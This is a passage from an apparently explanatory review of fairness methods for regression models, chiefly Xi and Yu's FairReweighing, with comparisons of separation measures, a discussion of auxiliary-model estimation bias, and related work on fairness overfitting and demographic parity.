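| Berk and colleagues | 0.518 | 1.096 | 0.023 | 0.553 | 1.130 | 0.043 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 0.522 | 1.099 | 0.024 | 0.548 | 1.134 | 0.046 |
| Narasimhan and colleagues | 0.533 | 1.113 | 0.036 | 0.474 | 1.166 | 0.065 |
| FairReweighing, neighbours | 0.543 | 1.032 | 0.014 | 0.562 | 1.099 | 0.022 |
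| FairReweighing, kernels | 0.516 | 1.036 | 0.017 | 0.567 | 1.105 | 0.023 |

FairReweighing reduced the separation gap by 70% to 75% on the law school data and by 88% on the crime data. Accuracy barely changed on the law school data but fell noticeably on the crime data. The small differences in R² on the law school data may be noise. The neighbour version has a higher R² than the untreated model but also a slightly higher mean squared error (0.074 against 0.073), which can't happen on a single test set, so the methods may have been tested on different random splits.

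The comparison does not test FairReweighing against another method designed for separation. In 2020, Steinberg and colleagues had tested their separation penalty on the same two datasets, and Romano and colleagues had also trained regression models for separation. Xi and Yu nevertheless call FairReweighing the first method designed to improve separation in regression.

Some of the remaining gap comes from density estimation. In a simulation of 5,000 people's jump heights, Xi and Yu could calculate the weights from the true distributions. These weights reduced the estimated gap for gender from 0.157 to 0.008, while estimated weights reduced it to about 0.017.

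### What the guarantee adds

Xi and Yu prove that a model trained with FairReweighing satisfies separation on its training data if the features X are independent of the group given the target. But Tang and Zhang point out that under this assumption, any prediction that uses only X already satisfies separation, with or without weights. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the model also takes the group as an input.

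Even then, deleting the group column works just as well under the assumption. The assumption holds in the exam example with the practice test, because the test score equals the mark plus noise. If the model also uses the group, ordinary training produces S1, which violates separation. On the weighted data, the group is unrelated to both the test score and the mark, so a linear regression gives it a coefficient of zero and produces the rescaled version of S2 from earlier, which satisfies separation. A linear regression on the original data without the group column gives exactly the same predictions.

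Reweighting can do better than deletion when the assumption fails. Suppose coaching raises the test scores of group 1 by 4 points without improving their marks. A linear regression trained without the group column makes predictions about 2 points higher for group 1 at the same mark. With the column kept and the data reweighted, the regression learns to subtract the 4 points, and separation holds. But if the test were noisier for one group, subtracting a constant couldn't fix the difference in spread.

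Xi and Yu don't test dropping the protected attribute as a separate treatment. Their law school model uses race as an input and their simulated one uses gender, so dropping those columns alone might produce some of the improvement over no treatment.

### A measure for continuous attributes

Some sensitive attributes are numbers, such as age or the percentage of a community's residents who are Black. A classifier can't output a probability for each of their values, so Xi and Yu use two linear regressions to predict A, one from the target and the prediction and the other from the target alone. They assume that each regression's errors are normally distributed, which turns its output into a density, and define

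separation measure = average of log [p(a | y, s) / p(a | y)]

If the two regressions have typical errors of σ₁ and σ₂ on the records used to fit them, the average over those records is log(σ₂/σ₁), the logarithm of the factor by which the prediction reduces the error in guessing A. It is zero exactly when the partial correlation between A and S given Y is zero. The measure is therefore a rescaled version of Darlington's 1971 rule for separation and, like that rule, can miss differences in spread.

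The paper's printed formulas mistakenly fit the second regression to the prediction instead of the target, which would measure sufficiency. In the exam example, the correct version gives 0.13 bits for S1 and 0 for S2, which satisfies separation. The printed version gives 0 for S1 and 0.08 for S2, so it would rank them in the wrong order.

The reported results fit the correct version. In the simulation, gender is an input to an ordinary least-squares regression. On the training data, the regression's errors are therefore uncorrelated with both gender and the predictions, so the printed version would be close to zero before reweighting. But Xi and Yu report 0.089 before reweighting and 0.008 after, so their calculation almost certainly used the target.

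They also applied the measure to the percentages of Black, white and Asian residents in the crime data, and reweighted for all three at once. With kernels, the measure fell from 0.201 to 0.022 for the Black percentage and from 0.274 to 0.022 for the white percentage, but R² also fell, from 0.635 to 0.493. The measure for the Asian percentage was only 0.002 before reweighting and did not change. The measure is never negative on the records used to fit a least-squares regression, because adding an input can't increase the error on those records. Its sign therefore can't show whether a group is favoured or disadvantaged, although Xi and Yu say it does.

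### Judging a model by the estimate that trained it

If a developer trains many models against an imperfect estimate and keeps the one with the lowest value, that model may be fairer than the others, or its estimate may be less accurate. Xu warns that estimates from an auxiliary model can systematically understate dependence when that model has the wrong form or too little training. The group classifier in the information penalty is an auxiliary model.

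Xu avoids auxiliary models by counting, which tends to overstate the gap instead. With K_Y target categories, K_S prediction categories, K_A groups and n records, the average error is approximately

K_Y (K_S − 1)(K_A − 1) / (2n)

in natural-log units. Counting requires categories, so a developer would have to bin a continuous target and prediction. With 20 bins for each, two groups and 10,000 records, the formula gives an error of about 0.03 bits, compared with a true separation gap of 0.13 bits for S1. Binning the target can add a false violation of its own.

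Steinberg and colleagues reduced the risk by training with the least-squares classifier but measuring the gaps on held-out data with two other estimators, a more flexible logistic regression and a method based on distances between neighbouring records. This makes their crime results more convincing, because a model that had merely exploited the least-squares classifier's errors would probably have scored worse on the other two.

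Xi and Yu's evidence on this point is weaker because they chose the kernel width by cross-validating their continuous-attribute measure on the training data, and then evaluated the models with the same measure. For the binary race attribute, the two measures from Steinberg and colleagues also improved, so the choice of width can't explain the whole gain. For the percentage of Black residents, they report only the measure used for tuning, which fell from 0.205 to 0.013 with kernels. A difference in spread could have gone undetected.

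Training can also fit chance patterns in the data. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained classifiers on the COMPAS data with several fairness penalties. The models were less fair on new data than on their training data, especially when the training set was small. With some penalties, this difference was twice as large as with ordinary training.

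Drawing half of each training batch from each group helped some methods much more than others. With 2,500 training records, it reduced the average difference between men's and women's predictions on new data from 0.026 to 0.003 for one method, but only from 0.136 to 0.126 for Prejudice Remover, which penalises mutual information. These tests used yes-or-no targets, so the reductions may differ in size for regression.

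*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2026) penalises the variance of the average prediction across values of the sensitive attribute. For S1, whose group averages are 50 and 60, this variance is 25. An auxiliary neural network estimates the average prediction at each value of the attribute, and training updates it as the main model changes.

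They fit the auxiliary network on one part of the training data and measure the main model's accuracy on another. They use a third part to choose settings and a fourth for the final test. They then fit a new auxiliary network to each half of the test data and evaluate it on the other, so the final score doesn't depend on the network used in training.

Across 21 partly simulated datasets and the crime data, with ten continuous demographic attributes, their method matched or improved on the trade-offs of existing methods, even though those methods could use more records to learn the target. However, the penalty and the final score both consider only average predictions, so a model would pass even if it doubled the distance of each prediction in one group from that group's average. The results also don't cover separation.

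A new auxiliary model protects against overfitting, but a different kind of measure can reveal errors that both auxiliary models share. *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022) takes this approach for insurance prices. Its main measure for continuous attributes is only an estimate from a neural network, so the paper adds a second measure that sorts people by the sensitive attribute into 50 groups of equal size. The choice of second measure matters, since Almajed and colleagues found that plain, ridge and lasso logistic regression rank models almost identically. If a developer trains with one of these classifiers and tests with another, agreement between the two is weak evidence about differences that a straight line can't capture.
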